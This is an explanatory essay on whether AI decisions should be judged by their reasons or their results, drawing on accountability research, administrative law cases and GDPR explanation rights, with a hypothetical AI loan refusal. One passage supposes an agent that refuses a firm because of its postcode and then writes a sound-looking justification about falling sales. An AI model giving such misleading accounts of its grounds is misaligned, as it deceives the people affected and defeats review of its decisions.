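# Judging AI decisions by their reasons or by their results

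## What it means to judge a decision by its process or its outcome

People judge a decision by how it was made, including the facts, rule and reasons behind it, or by what happened afterwards. Courts that review government agencies mostly look at the reasons, while engineers who test brakes mostly look at whether the car stops. The choice is more pressing now that organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort medical images, screen job applicants, take down posts and assess borrowers. In many of these cases nobody can tell on the day whether the system was right, and sometimes nobody can ever tell.

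### Who answers to whom

Both ways of judging are forms of accountability, a word with many meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 conceptions of it. Bovens gives a narrower and more useful definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union. In his definition, one party, the actor, must explain what it did to another party, the forum, and defend it. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may suffer consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a boss, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

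In practice, accountability has three steps: the actor tells the forum what it did, the forum questions the account, and then the forum judges. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. They need not follow, but Bovens requires that they be possible, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information. Transparency alone is not enough, because a company that publishes its data for anyone to read has not yet answered to anybody in particular. Accountability also comes after the fact. Consulting people before a decision may be wise, but it is not accountability. Bovens adds, however, that the prospect of having to answer later affects what people do beforehand.

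An AI system does not fit easily into the role of the actor. Cranefield and Oren explore what it would take for software agents to give and demand accounts themselves, but that is a research agenda. Regulators instead treat the organisation as the actor. In a January 2026 report on AI agents, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), holds organisations responsible for the data protection compliance of any agent they develop, deploy or build into their systems. The regulator wrote that AI agency "does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility" (quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026). It is sometimes harder to tell which organisation is responsible, because several vendors may have contributed to one agent, and the ICO lists this among the new risks. But a bank that uses an agent still has to explain what the software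 did as part of the bank's own conduct.

### Process, outcome and luck

That conduct can include both procedures and results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes two pure forms of accountability. People answer for how they did the job under process accountability and for what they delivered under outcome accountability, with minimal regard for the other in each case. Most real organisations use hybrid accountability, in which the forum applies both standards and gives each a weight. A school inspector, for example, may look at both lesson plans and exam results.

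Patil and colleagues note that arguments over how much weight to give process and outcomes can become acrimonious in fields as different as intelligence analysis, schooling and health care. Supporters of process accountability complain that judging people by results they could not control rewards luck, while supporters of outcome accountability object that people can follow every accepted procedure, fail, and use the procedure as an excuse.

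Luck can give a bad decision a better outcome than a good one. For example, one ticket costs 10 euros and pays 20 euros unless a fair die lands on six. Buying it is a good decision, because the buyer comes out ahead five times out of six and gains 6.67 euros on average. A second ticket also costs 10 euros but pays 20 euros only if the same die lands on six. Buying it is a bad decision, because the buyer loses 6.67 euros on average. If the die is rolled once and lands on six, the first buyer loses 10 euros and the second gains 10.

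"A decision is therefore a bet", wrote the psychologist Ward Edwards, in a line that Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote with approval. Whether it was a good bet depends on the stakes and the odds. It follows, for Baron and Hershey, that information which arrived only after the decision is irrelevant to the quality of the decision, and that includes the result. Poker players have learned this the expensive way. As the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) explains, the right play is the one with the highest chance of winning, even if that chance is only 51%, so a good player can be right and lose almost half the time. Players call it "resulting" when someone judges a play by how the hand ended, and they do not mean it kindly. (Psychologists call the habit outcome bias.)

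Results can still be useful. If each buyer bought 600 tickets, with a fresh roll for each, the sensible one would almost certainly end up about 4,000 euros ahead and the foolish one about 4,000 euros behind. An onlooker who knew nothing about the odds could tell which of them had bet well. Baron and Hershey accept that results can correct beliefs about the odds, but only across a run of similar decisions. They also accept that a judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably treat a bad result as a hint of a bad decision, especially when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead.

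### Four reasons why nobody may know

With the die, everyone knows the odds, the result comes in seconds and nobody argues about who won. Real decisions are rarely this easy to judge. When an AI system makes a decision, people may not know whether it is correct for any of four reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The result of a decision may come late. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 106,000 women, an AI system gave mammograms a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read the image. Sending an image to a single reader is a mistake if that reader misses a cancer that a second would have caught, but nobody knows about a missed cancer until a doctor diagnoses it later. The researchers therefore had to count interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*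 (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines as cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The last participants completed their two years by December 2025. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, there were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. Chance could easily produce a gap of eleven, though the trial was designed only to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse. These totals measure how well the screening method works, but they are little help in judging whether the score for any one woman was right.

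Sometimes the result never comes, because nobody tried the alternative. ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016), a short text for managers, makes the general point that we see only the results of the option somebody chose. If software rejects a job applicant, the employer will find out how the people it hired perform, but never how the rejected applicant would have performed. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

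In other cases, people disagree about what counts as right even when all the facts are known. Suppose a platform's AI system removes a post as hateful. One reader sees abuse, another sees satire, and no later event will show who is right. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) calls a claim "unsettled" when it can't be decided by inspecting the thing in question or by mechanically applying an agreed rule. The category also includes cases where the evidence is incomplete or the answer may change. EU law requires platforms to send the affected user a statement of reasons, including why the content falls under the rule. Brandes drew 25 of these statements from a public database, one from each of 25 platforms, had a language model code them and checked its work. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, so a user who disagreed with one of those removals would have had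 little to argue with.

Finally, a right answer may exist, but the reviewer may lack the skill to recognise it. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) presents Decision2Care, an AI agent that proposes medical orders. For each stage, it records the evidence available and the probability it gave to each option. A specialist could use that record to judge whether the order was sound, but the patient, or the clerk who handles the patient's complaint, might not be able to. A better-qualified reviewer, if one is available, can resolve this kind of ignorance.

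### Scores, recommendations and agents

What the AI system does also matters. In the MASAI trial it produced a score, and people had decided in advance what would follow from a high or low one. Scores are the easiest output to check in bulk, because a researcher can compare thousands of them with what happened later.

Decision2Care makes a recommendation, which a clinician can approve, modify or reject, so the decision is formally the clinician's. But a person's approval means little if they lacked the time, information or authority to refuse. This is a current problem in hiring. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the legal publisher Chambers, its main finding was that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement, without realizing it.

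An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction at each step. According to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, the ICO expects such systems to take in many kinds of input, make plans and divide up tasks, use tools and run code, deal with people and other agents, and learn from feedback. There may be no single moment of decision to inspect. If an agent copies a figure from the wrong page in its second step, the decision can be wrong even if every later step is flawless, and a reviewer who looked only at the last step would miss the error.

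### A loan of 20,000 euros

Suppose a small firm applies for a loan of 20,000 euros from a public lender, a state-owned bank that finances such firms. The lender's AI agent reads the application, collects the firm's accounts, estimates the risk of default, applies the lender's rules and refuses the loan. No employee looks at the file. If the agent had granted the loan, the lender would have known after two years whether the firm repaid. Because the agent refused, the firm never gets the chance to show whether it would have repaid.

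The case is invented and goes a step beyond the practice that public lenders describe. *Public Development Finance Observer* (2026), from the Public Development Finance Research Program at Peking University, found that Freddie Mac, the American mortgage financier, uses AI to score and pre-assess loans but leaves final responsibility with human underwriters. The Korea Housing Finance Corporation plans to use AI agents to check standard documents and route simple cases. The report advises public lenders to use AI only as decision support. Its evidence comes mostly from the institutions' own announcements, so it may miss systems they don't publicize.

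Commercial banks are moving in the same direction. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their rules. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that AI agents at First Internet Bank of Indiana have cut the compliance review of a small-business loan application from 8–10 hours to less than one. Letting an agent send the refusal itself would not be a big further step.

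This refusal can involve all four kinds of ignorance. Repayment takes two years to observe, and if the loan is refused, it can't be observed at all. People may also disagree about the right decision, because a public lender has to balance development against financial viability. A minister might see a loan that kept five people in work for two years and then defaulted as a success, while an auditor might see it as a loss. The firm's owner probably cannot tell a sound credit assessment from a poor one.

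Suppose the owner asks why the lender refused the loan. The lender might answer that a fall in sales raised the firm's estimated risk, which explains how the decision came about. Or it might answer that its rules forbid lending above a certain level of risk, that the limit protects public money, and that this firm was over it. These are reasons offered to justify the refusal. Brandes distinguishes explanation from justification, and treats whether the reasons are adequate and whether the decision was right as separate questions. For example, the lender could have excellent reasons for refusing a firm that would have repaid the loan in full.

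### Three ways to hold the lender to account

One position is that a decision should be judged by its reasons. The lender keeps a record of the facts, the rule, the reasons and who or what decided, and a court or an ombudsman examines whether the record supports the refusal. Courts already use similar records to review the decisions of government agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI will require a new kind of record, because an advanced system's reasons, if they exist anywhere, lie in patterns of internal activity that people cannot readily interpret.

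Another position is to judge the results. A supervisor sets a standard, such as the share of loans that borrowers must repay, and holds the lender to it whatever reasons the agent gave. Others would rather audit the system than start from a single refusal. They want an examiner, from inside or outside the lender, to test the agent on many applications and inspect the procedures around it against a stated standard.

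Supporters of these positions disagree about several things:

- Do people and organisations decide better when they must answer for their process or for their results?
- Does the explanation that an AI agent writes reflect what produced the refusal, or did the agent compose it afterwards?
- How many loans, and how many years, does it take before repayment figures show anything about the agent, when the refused firms are missing from them?
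- What does the lender owe the owner of this particular firm, who has one refusal in hand and little use for averages?
- What should the lender and its supervisors do in the meantime, while the agent goes on deciding and the results are not in?

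## Administrative law: the case for judging a decision by its reasons

The lender in the loan example is a public body, so in many countries the owner of the refused firm could take it to court. The judge would probably know less about credit risk than the lender does, and no more than anyone else about whether the firm would have repaid. Judges have been in this position for more than a century. Under administrative law, which governs how public authorities use their powers, they deal with it by leaving the decision to the authority and examining its reasons.

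### Reviewing what a judge cannot redo

Legislatures hand decisions about railway rates or exhaust fumes to specialised agencies because they lack the knowledge and time to make them, and judges lack both too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* traces how US courts, as the subject matter grew more technical, increasingly asked for a record, reasons and disclosure of the data as substitutes for checking the substance. It quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," while the Supreme Court was deliberating on a 1984 air pollution case.

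Besides expertise, the argument rests on the legislature having given the choice to the agency. A judge who replaced every decision they disliked would take that choice away. If the judge asks only whether the officials considered the right matters and gave reasons at the time, the choice stays with the agency and the officials are still accountable. Judges can do this without knowing the right answer, waiting for the result, or finding out what would have happened if the agency had decided differently.

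English judges work in much the same way. In his lecture *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that judges typically consider whether the authority followed a fair procedure, stayed within its legal powers and chose something within the range of reasonable responses, rather than whether its decision was a good one.

### How a US court reviews a decision

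A US court reviewing an agency's decision starts with the grounds the agency gave. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The SEC found no fraud, but it approved a plan that made the managers give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest. It reasoned that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way. The Supreme Court found that courts had not forbidden it. The SEC's lawyers offered the better argument that managers control the timing of a reorganisation, and that the SEC knew from experience what that could lead to. The court accepted that the SEC might have made a rule on that basis.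 But the SEC hadn't done so, and the court refused to uphold its order on grounds the SEC had not used.

Courts are less strict with lower courts and Congress than with agencies. An appeal court will uphold a lower court's correct result even if the reasoning was wrong, and courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, as *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out. The US Supreme Court's reason for the difference was that an appeal court is entitled to supply a missing legal argument itself, but not to make a policy judgement that Congress left to an agency.

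The judge also needs something to check the grounds against. In the US Supreme Court case *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), residents and conservation groups challenged the Secretary of Transportation's approval of a six-lane motorway through a Memphis park. Congress had forbidden such roads unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and the Secretary had never explained why there was none. His lawyers submitted sworn statements, written for the lawsuit, saying that he had made the decision himself and that it was sound. The court held that these were no basis for review and told the lower court to examine the full record that had been before the Secretary when he decided. It added that judges should usually avoid questioning officials about their mental processes, but might have to here because the Secretary had left no findings.

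The judge then looks for a link between the grounds and the record. In 1977 US road safety officials ordered car makers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which they estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The officials expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 the makers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and people could easily detach most of those belts and leave them detached. The agency concluded that the rule might do little good and dropped it. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court looked for a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made" and did not find one. The agency had not adequately explained why, if detachable belts were the problem, it did not insist on airbags or on belts that do not detach.

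The same judgment lists what normally makes an agency's rule "arbitrary and capricious", the statutory phrase for unlawful:

- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- it entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem
- its explanation contradicts the evidence in front of it
- its view is too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion

A judge can apply most of this list without a view on how many lives airbags save. Justice Rehnquist dissented from part of the judgment in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Assn. of United States, Inc. v. State Farm*, but he agreed that the agency had to explain its decision on airbags. He also stressed that the agency could keep that decision if it could give a rational explanation.

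An agency may think of better reasons for a decision after someone sues over it. In September 2017 the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended a programme that shielded from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in her explanation, her successor added new reasons in a memorandum. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the US Supreme Court refused to consider them. The department could explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision, but it could not attach new reasons to the old one. The court thought that this rule keeps agencies accountable to the public, reassures people that the reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit, and keeps review orderly. According to Oyez's *Department of Homeland Security v.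 Regents of the University of California*, Justice Kavanaugh disagreed, as he thought the later memorandum reasonably explained the decision and should have counted.

A judge who finds an agency's reasons inadequate normally sends the decision back to the agency. This can change the result, because an agency that has to look for good reasons does not always find them. The motorway never went through Overton Park, and in 1984 the Department of Transportation brought back a requirement for automatic protection in cars. But the SEC reached the same result on the managers' shares with rewritten reasons, and won when the case came back to the US Supreme Court in 1947.

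If a US-style court reviewed the loan refusal, the judge would ask for the firm's accounts, the risk estimate and the lending rule that the agent had when it decided. The judge would ask whether the agent had ignored something important, such as a signed contract that made up for the fall in sales. If the lender's lawyers had asked a language model for a more convincing explanation after the owner sued, the judge would disregard that explanation. If the owner won, the court would order a new decision, which might well be another refusal.

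This demanding kind of review may not survive in the United States. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, notes that it is hard to find in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs US agencies. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld an agency's order merely because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. Most of today's judges say they follow the text of statutes closely, and they could return to that more lenient standard. Pierce hopes they will not, and judges relied on the stricter duty in a unanimous opinion as recently as 2025.

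### The European Union, England and Canada

Other legal systems also require reasons, but they differ in who must give them and when. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's legal acts to state their reasons. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the duty to give reasons part of a right to good administration. Both provisions apply to the EU's own institutions, while national authorities have duties under national law. The EU's Court of Justice expects reasons to be clear enough for the person affected to see why the institution acted and for judges to review it. The institution must normally give its reasons with the decision. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* examines what happens when EU bodies rely on AI, and concludes that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several things unclear.

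English law imposes no general duty on officials to give reasons, but statutes often do, and judges add the duty where fairness requires it. In *Doody* (1993), for example, the House of Lords held that when the Home Secretary fixed how long a prisoner had to serve, he had to show "how his mind is working". Sales describes English courts as more lenient than American ones about reasons given late. Officials who had to give reasons at the time cannot ordinarily change or expand them later. Where officials gave none, judges have sometimes accepted an explanation from later letters.

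English law also requires officials to inform themselves before they decide. The duty comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester, which *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) retells. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, and the education minister ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to abolish them. He doubted that it could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not established whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers, and he lost the case. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

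The duty is limited, because later judges have held that how far to inquire is mainly the authority's decision. They step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, so a challenger must show more than that further inquiry would have been sensible.

Canada's Supreme Court put reasons at the centre of judicial review in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies, and an official cancelled his citizenship certificate. The court held that judges should begin with the official's reasons and ask whether they make the decision justified, transparent and intelligible to the person it affects. The more a decision can harm someone, the better its reasons have to be. The official had relied on an exception for the children of foreign representatives without addressing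 strong signs that it applied only if the parents had diplomatic privileges. The judges didn't send the case back to the official, because they thought only one answer was possible.

Some countries limit which decisions a machine may take. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a comparison of several legal systems, Ferrari Zumbini reports that since 2017 Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only where the official would have no discretion. Other countries focus on access to the software. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to open the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a social benefit. Ferrari Zumbini warns that source code alone may not help people much if they can't understand it.

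### What reasons are supposed to do

The practical case is that reasons expose mistakes. A person who knows why an authority turned them down can argue that it misread a figure or applied the wrong rule, and a judge can check. Officials who expect this scrutiny may also take more care, although whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason also commits the person who gives it, because it is always more general than the decision it supports. If the lender refuses a firm because its sales fell by a third, it commits itself to refusing other firms whose sales fall by a third. It can still make exceptions, but it owes the next applicant an explanation of the difference. When a language model writes a fresh justification for each file, this commitment has no effect unless somebody makes sure that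 the agent treats the next such firm the same way.

In *Small Things Like Reasons Are Put in a Jar* (2001), the American administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw argued on moral grounds that an authority owes people reasons even when the reasons wouldn't change anything. In his view, an authority that makes people obey without giving reasons treats them as objects to be managed. By giving reasons, it treats them as people who can understand, argue and perhaps agree.

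These arguments have different implications when a machine writes the reasons. Who wrote the explanation may not matter for exposing a mistake, as long as the person affected can check it, but it may matter a great deal if reasons are a form of respect between people.

### Reasons without a reasoner

Some European legal scholars argue that automated decisions need no special standard. When a caseworker refuses a benefit, the authority has to explain in plain language how the law applies to the facts, so that the person can challenge the refusal. It does not have to explain what happened in the caseworker's brain. These scholars would hold an authority that uses AI to the same standard, however opaque the software is. Their approach also keeps the authority responsible for the decision.

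The argument works well for errors that are visible in the written reasons. If the lender's rule requires three years of accounts and the agent looked at two, the owner can challenge the decision without knowing how the agent works. The argument works less well when the stated reasons are sound but something else produced the decision. Suppose the agent marked the firm down because of its postcode and then wrote two faultless paragraphs about falling sales. Those paragraphs might satisfy a judge who read only the letter, but they would be an after-the-fact rationalization, which the American cases try to exclude. The standard for human decisions therefore assumes that the written reasons reflect the real grounds, and whether they do for AI systems is an empirical question.

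Pasquale raises a different objection in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). He accepts automation for simple, low-stakes cases such as fishing licences. In most other cases he wants a responsible human to work out the reasons, even if a machine could produce good ones. His example is Nevada's plan to have a Google AI service draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, which the state expected to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews and signs each draft. If a tired referee signs a draft that gets the facts wrong, the mistake may be hard to undo, because a court hearing an appeal can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's.

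Pasquale thinks an AI system is not comparable to a clerk who drafts for a busy judge, because a clerk applies the law to a world the clerk has lived in, while a language model predicts the next word. This argument is weaker than his legal one, since a prediction can still be correct, and a claimant who wants the right benefit may not care how the referee's office arrived at it. The legal argument draws on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a site that Aboriginal women held sacred. A minister had to "consider" the representations people had sent him. He read a summary, and the judges held that this was not enough, because he had to apply his own mind to what people had written. The same reasoning applies to a summary written by a machine instead of a human assistant.

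Catching an official who breaks this rule is much harder. The US Supreme Court said in the Memphis motorway case that judges usually avoid inquiring into officials' thinking, and that where an agency made findings at the time, they require strong evidence of bad faith before doing so. This restraint protects honest officials from cross-examination, along with those who sign whatever the software drafts. Pasquale concedes that it may be very difficult to find out afterwards whether a decision-maker thought about the losing side's arguments or left them to a machine.

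Sales thinks courts could in principle be more willing to accept a later explanation for an automated decision, because a system may not be able to explain each decision on the spot without losing the speed that made it attractive. He would still have courts read that explanation with care, especially if the responsible official can't personally say why the system decided as it did. He also raises the prior question of whether the authority had the legal power to decide by machine at all. Where Parliament gave an official discretion, the official has to be willing to look at unusual cases. A lender whose agent refused every firm above a fixed risk limit, with nobody able to make an exception, might lose on that point even if the agent's written reasons were good.

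Huq argued in December 2026 that the *Tameside* duty, which concerns what officials should know before they decide, applies when a person makes the decision on an AI system's recommendation. If the recommendation materially influences the decision, the official should look beyond the facts of the case and ask whether the system is suitable for the task and reliable enough. How much the official should ask depends on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on English administrative law, doubts that the present test is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it is to know nothing about the system's reliability.

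Huq's argument brings results into a review of reasons. An official can only learn how reliable a credit model is from how its past predictions turned out, so good process would include some knowledge of outcomes. Sales similarly wants judges to ask whether officials considered a system's accuracy in live use. But Huq is proposing how judges should extend the duty. Under the current test, judges leave officials a good deal of freedom to decide how much to find out.

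### Judgments that nobody could find

In India, the Bombay High Court on 30 October 2026 quashed an order that the Commissioner of Customs in Mumbai had made in August against a company called Quanta Logistics. Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026) describes the case. The company said that the Commissioner had used AI without thinking independently, and that two Supreme Court judgments he cited appear in no law report or database. It had asked him for copies and received none. The Commissioner's lawyers agreed that the court could quash the order and send it back, and the court set a timetable for a new decision by the end of December. Because the parties agreed, the judges did not have to decide whether the two judgments exist or whether anyone had used AI.

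In a similar case, a customs officer in Surat had imposed a penalty of 4.25 billion rupees for passing off natural diamonds as lab-grown. This time the judges, of India's Supreme Court, looked up the officer's citations themselves and found that some of the cases did not exist, according to the text published by Supreme Court Cases. SCC Online's *Supreme Court sets aside ₹425.27-crore Customs penalty order* (2026) reports that the court thought it unnecessary to consider whether the penalty was justified. The judges compared AI to training wheels and called it "imprudent and dangerous" to give it the pilot's seat, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court and AI*. *Contestability* adds that the matter went back to a different officer of the same rank.

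These cases show review of reasons at its best, because nobody had to know what was in the consignment, or wait for anything to happen, to see that the order could not stand. They also show how much such review depends on someone checking the reasons. The Gujarat High Court had already dismissed a challenge to the diamond penalty in January. There had also been a public warning in October 2025, when the Bombay High Court quashed a tax assessment that relied on invented cases and told officials to cross-check what AI gives them (ThePrint, *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws*, 2025).

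A false citation is also unusually easy to catch, because judgments are public. Contestability contrasts a false citation with an imaginary order that rests on an unexplained risk score. An importer can't look up the score. They would have to ask the authority, and that helps only if the authority kept the data behind the score and someone there has the power to run it again. Similarly, the owner of the refused firm can check "your sales fell by a third" against their own books, but not "your risk of default is too high".

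### The cost of procedure

The most serious objection to all this is that it slows government down. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that American lawyers call for more procedure whenever they worry about an agency's legitimacy. Each new requirement takes up staff time and gives well-funded opponents another way to delay the agency's work. Bagley argued that citizens also judge a government by whether it gets things done, so procedure can undermine the legitimacy it was meant to protect.

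US officials recently took three years to change one number, the limit on fine particles in the air, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. They had to process 700,000 comments, and they introduced the new limit with a 200-page explanation, although the statute asks for a "concise general statement". Much of such a document is defensive, written with a judge in mind who may one day ask whether the officials overlooked something.

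In his 1943 dissent in the case about the managers' shares, Justice Black warned that demands for detailed findings could sink agencies in a "quagmire of minutiae", and he doubted that more words would make the SEC's purpose any clearer. Justice Frankfurter replied for the majority that the SEC did not have to explain itself in any particular manner or "with artistic refinement", as long as it acted on grounds that could support its order. Forty years later, the US Supreme Court likewise accepted that judges should uphold a decision of "less than ideal clarity" if they can reasonably follow the agency's path.

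So a defender of reasons can concede much of Bagley's complaint. The basic duty to give reasons is modest, but litigation and case law have made it burdensome. Congress or the courts could remove some of the added requirements without letting agencies act for no reason. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a different way to reduce the burden, in which courts would defer to agencies that properly audit their AI tools. The air quality limit also applies to a whole country, so it needs a longer justification than the refusal of one loan. The reasons for that refusal should fit on a page, and a lender that can't provide them probably shouldn't have refused the loan.

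Pierce partly defends even the slowness. American presidents now try to reverse their predecessors' policies outright, and the government's lawyers changed position before the Supreme Court as many as 20 times in a recent three-year period, compared with about once every two years in the past. If each new administration has to support its reversals with evidence, fewer will go through. This is a good argument for making national policy hard to change, but a weak one for making someone wait for a benefit or a loan.

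AI could greatly reduce the work of writing reasons, as Nevada hopes, but it does not reduce the work of checking them as much. The judges in the diamond case still had to look up the officer's citations one at a time.

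## Data protection law and the right to an explanation

Administrative law helps the owner of the refused firm only because the lender is a public body. A private bank, phone company or employer can usually turn people down without defending its reasons in court. In the European Union, data protection law fills part of this gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers companies as well as public bodies when they process data about people. It does not protect data about companies, so suppose the owner is a sole trader who would owe the 20,000 euros personally. The accounts the lender's agent read are then data about a person.

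### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

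An organisation has to tell people about such decision-making when it collects data from them (Article 13), when it obtains their data elsewhere (Article 14), and when they ask (Article 15). Each time, it must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them the significance and likely consequences of the decision-making for them.

None of these articles mentions an explanation. The word appears in Recital 71, which gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and lists safeguards people should have, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the introductory passages of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a right by itself.

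### Did the right exist?

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi published *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. For example, a lender can tell people before they apply that it looks at sales, debts and repayment history, but it can tell an applicant that it refused them because their sales fell by a third only after it has made the decision. In their view, Articles 13 to 15 promised only the general kind of explanation. Organisations normally give the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before any decision is made, and Article 15 uses the same words. The drafting history also supported their reading. The European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in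 the binding text, but the final law mentions it only in Recital 71.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a fully automated system could be kept separate from explaining a particular decision, because someone who knows how the system works and what data went into it can work out why it decided as it did. A borrower could do this for a rule with three conditions, but only in theory for a model that combines hundreds of variables, so for such a model their argument holds in practice only if the lender does it.

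In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale asked whether a right to an explanation would help anyone. They pointed out that most people lack the time and expertise to use an explanation, and that one person's explanation can't show whether a system treats a whole group badly. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives individuals information and then leaves them to police the system. They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments and certification, which examine the system rather than a single decision.

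### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by splitting the work. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan to an applicant SCHUFA had scored, the applicant asked the agency for details. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the weights secret and argued that the banks made the decisions.

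The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If the bank's refusal had counted as the only decision, the borrower couldn't have got an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and the agency wouldn't have had to explain it.

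The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign whatever the software recommends. The Court did not say how often the clerk has to disagree with the score before the score stops counting as the decision. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court turned to the explanation itself fourteen months later. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", although the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very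 good.

An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this did not meet the company's duty under Article 15. The ruling became final, but the company provided nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, declined because it thought the company had already disclosed enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to know.

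In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15, covering both how the mechanism worked and the result it produced. The court used Recital 71 to interpret the article, and reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand why it went against them. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument eight years earlier.

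The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", because if the operator acted on one assessment and the company explained another, CK would learn nothing about her refusal. The Court therefore held that if the real profiling gave a different result from the equally weighted score, the company has to explain the difference. American judges have a similar aim when they refuse to consider reasons that an agency thought of after somebody sued. But an American agency also has to justify its choice, whereas a credit agency can satisfy Article 15 by accurately describing how it reached a score, without showing that the method was sensible.

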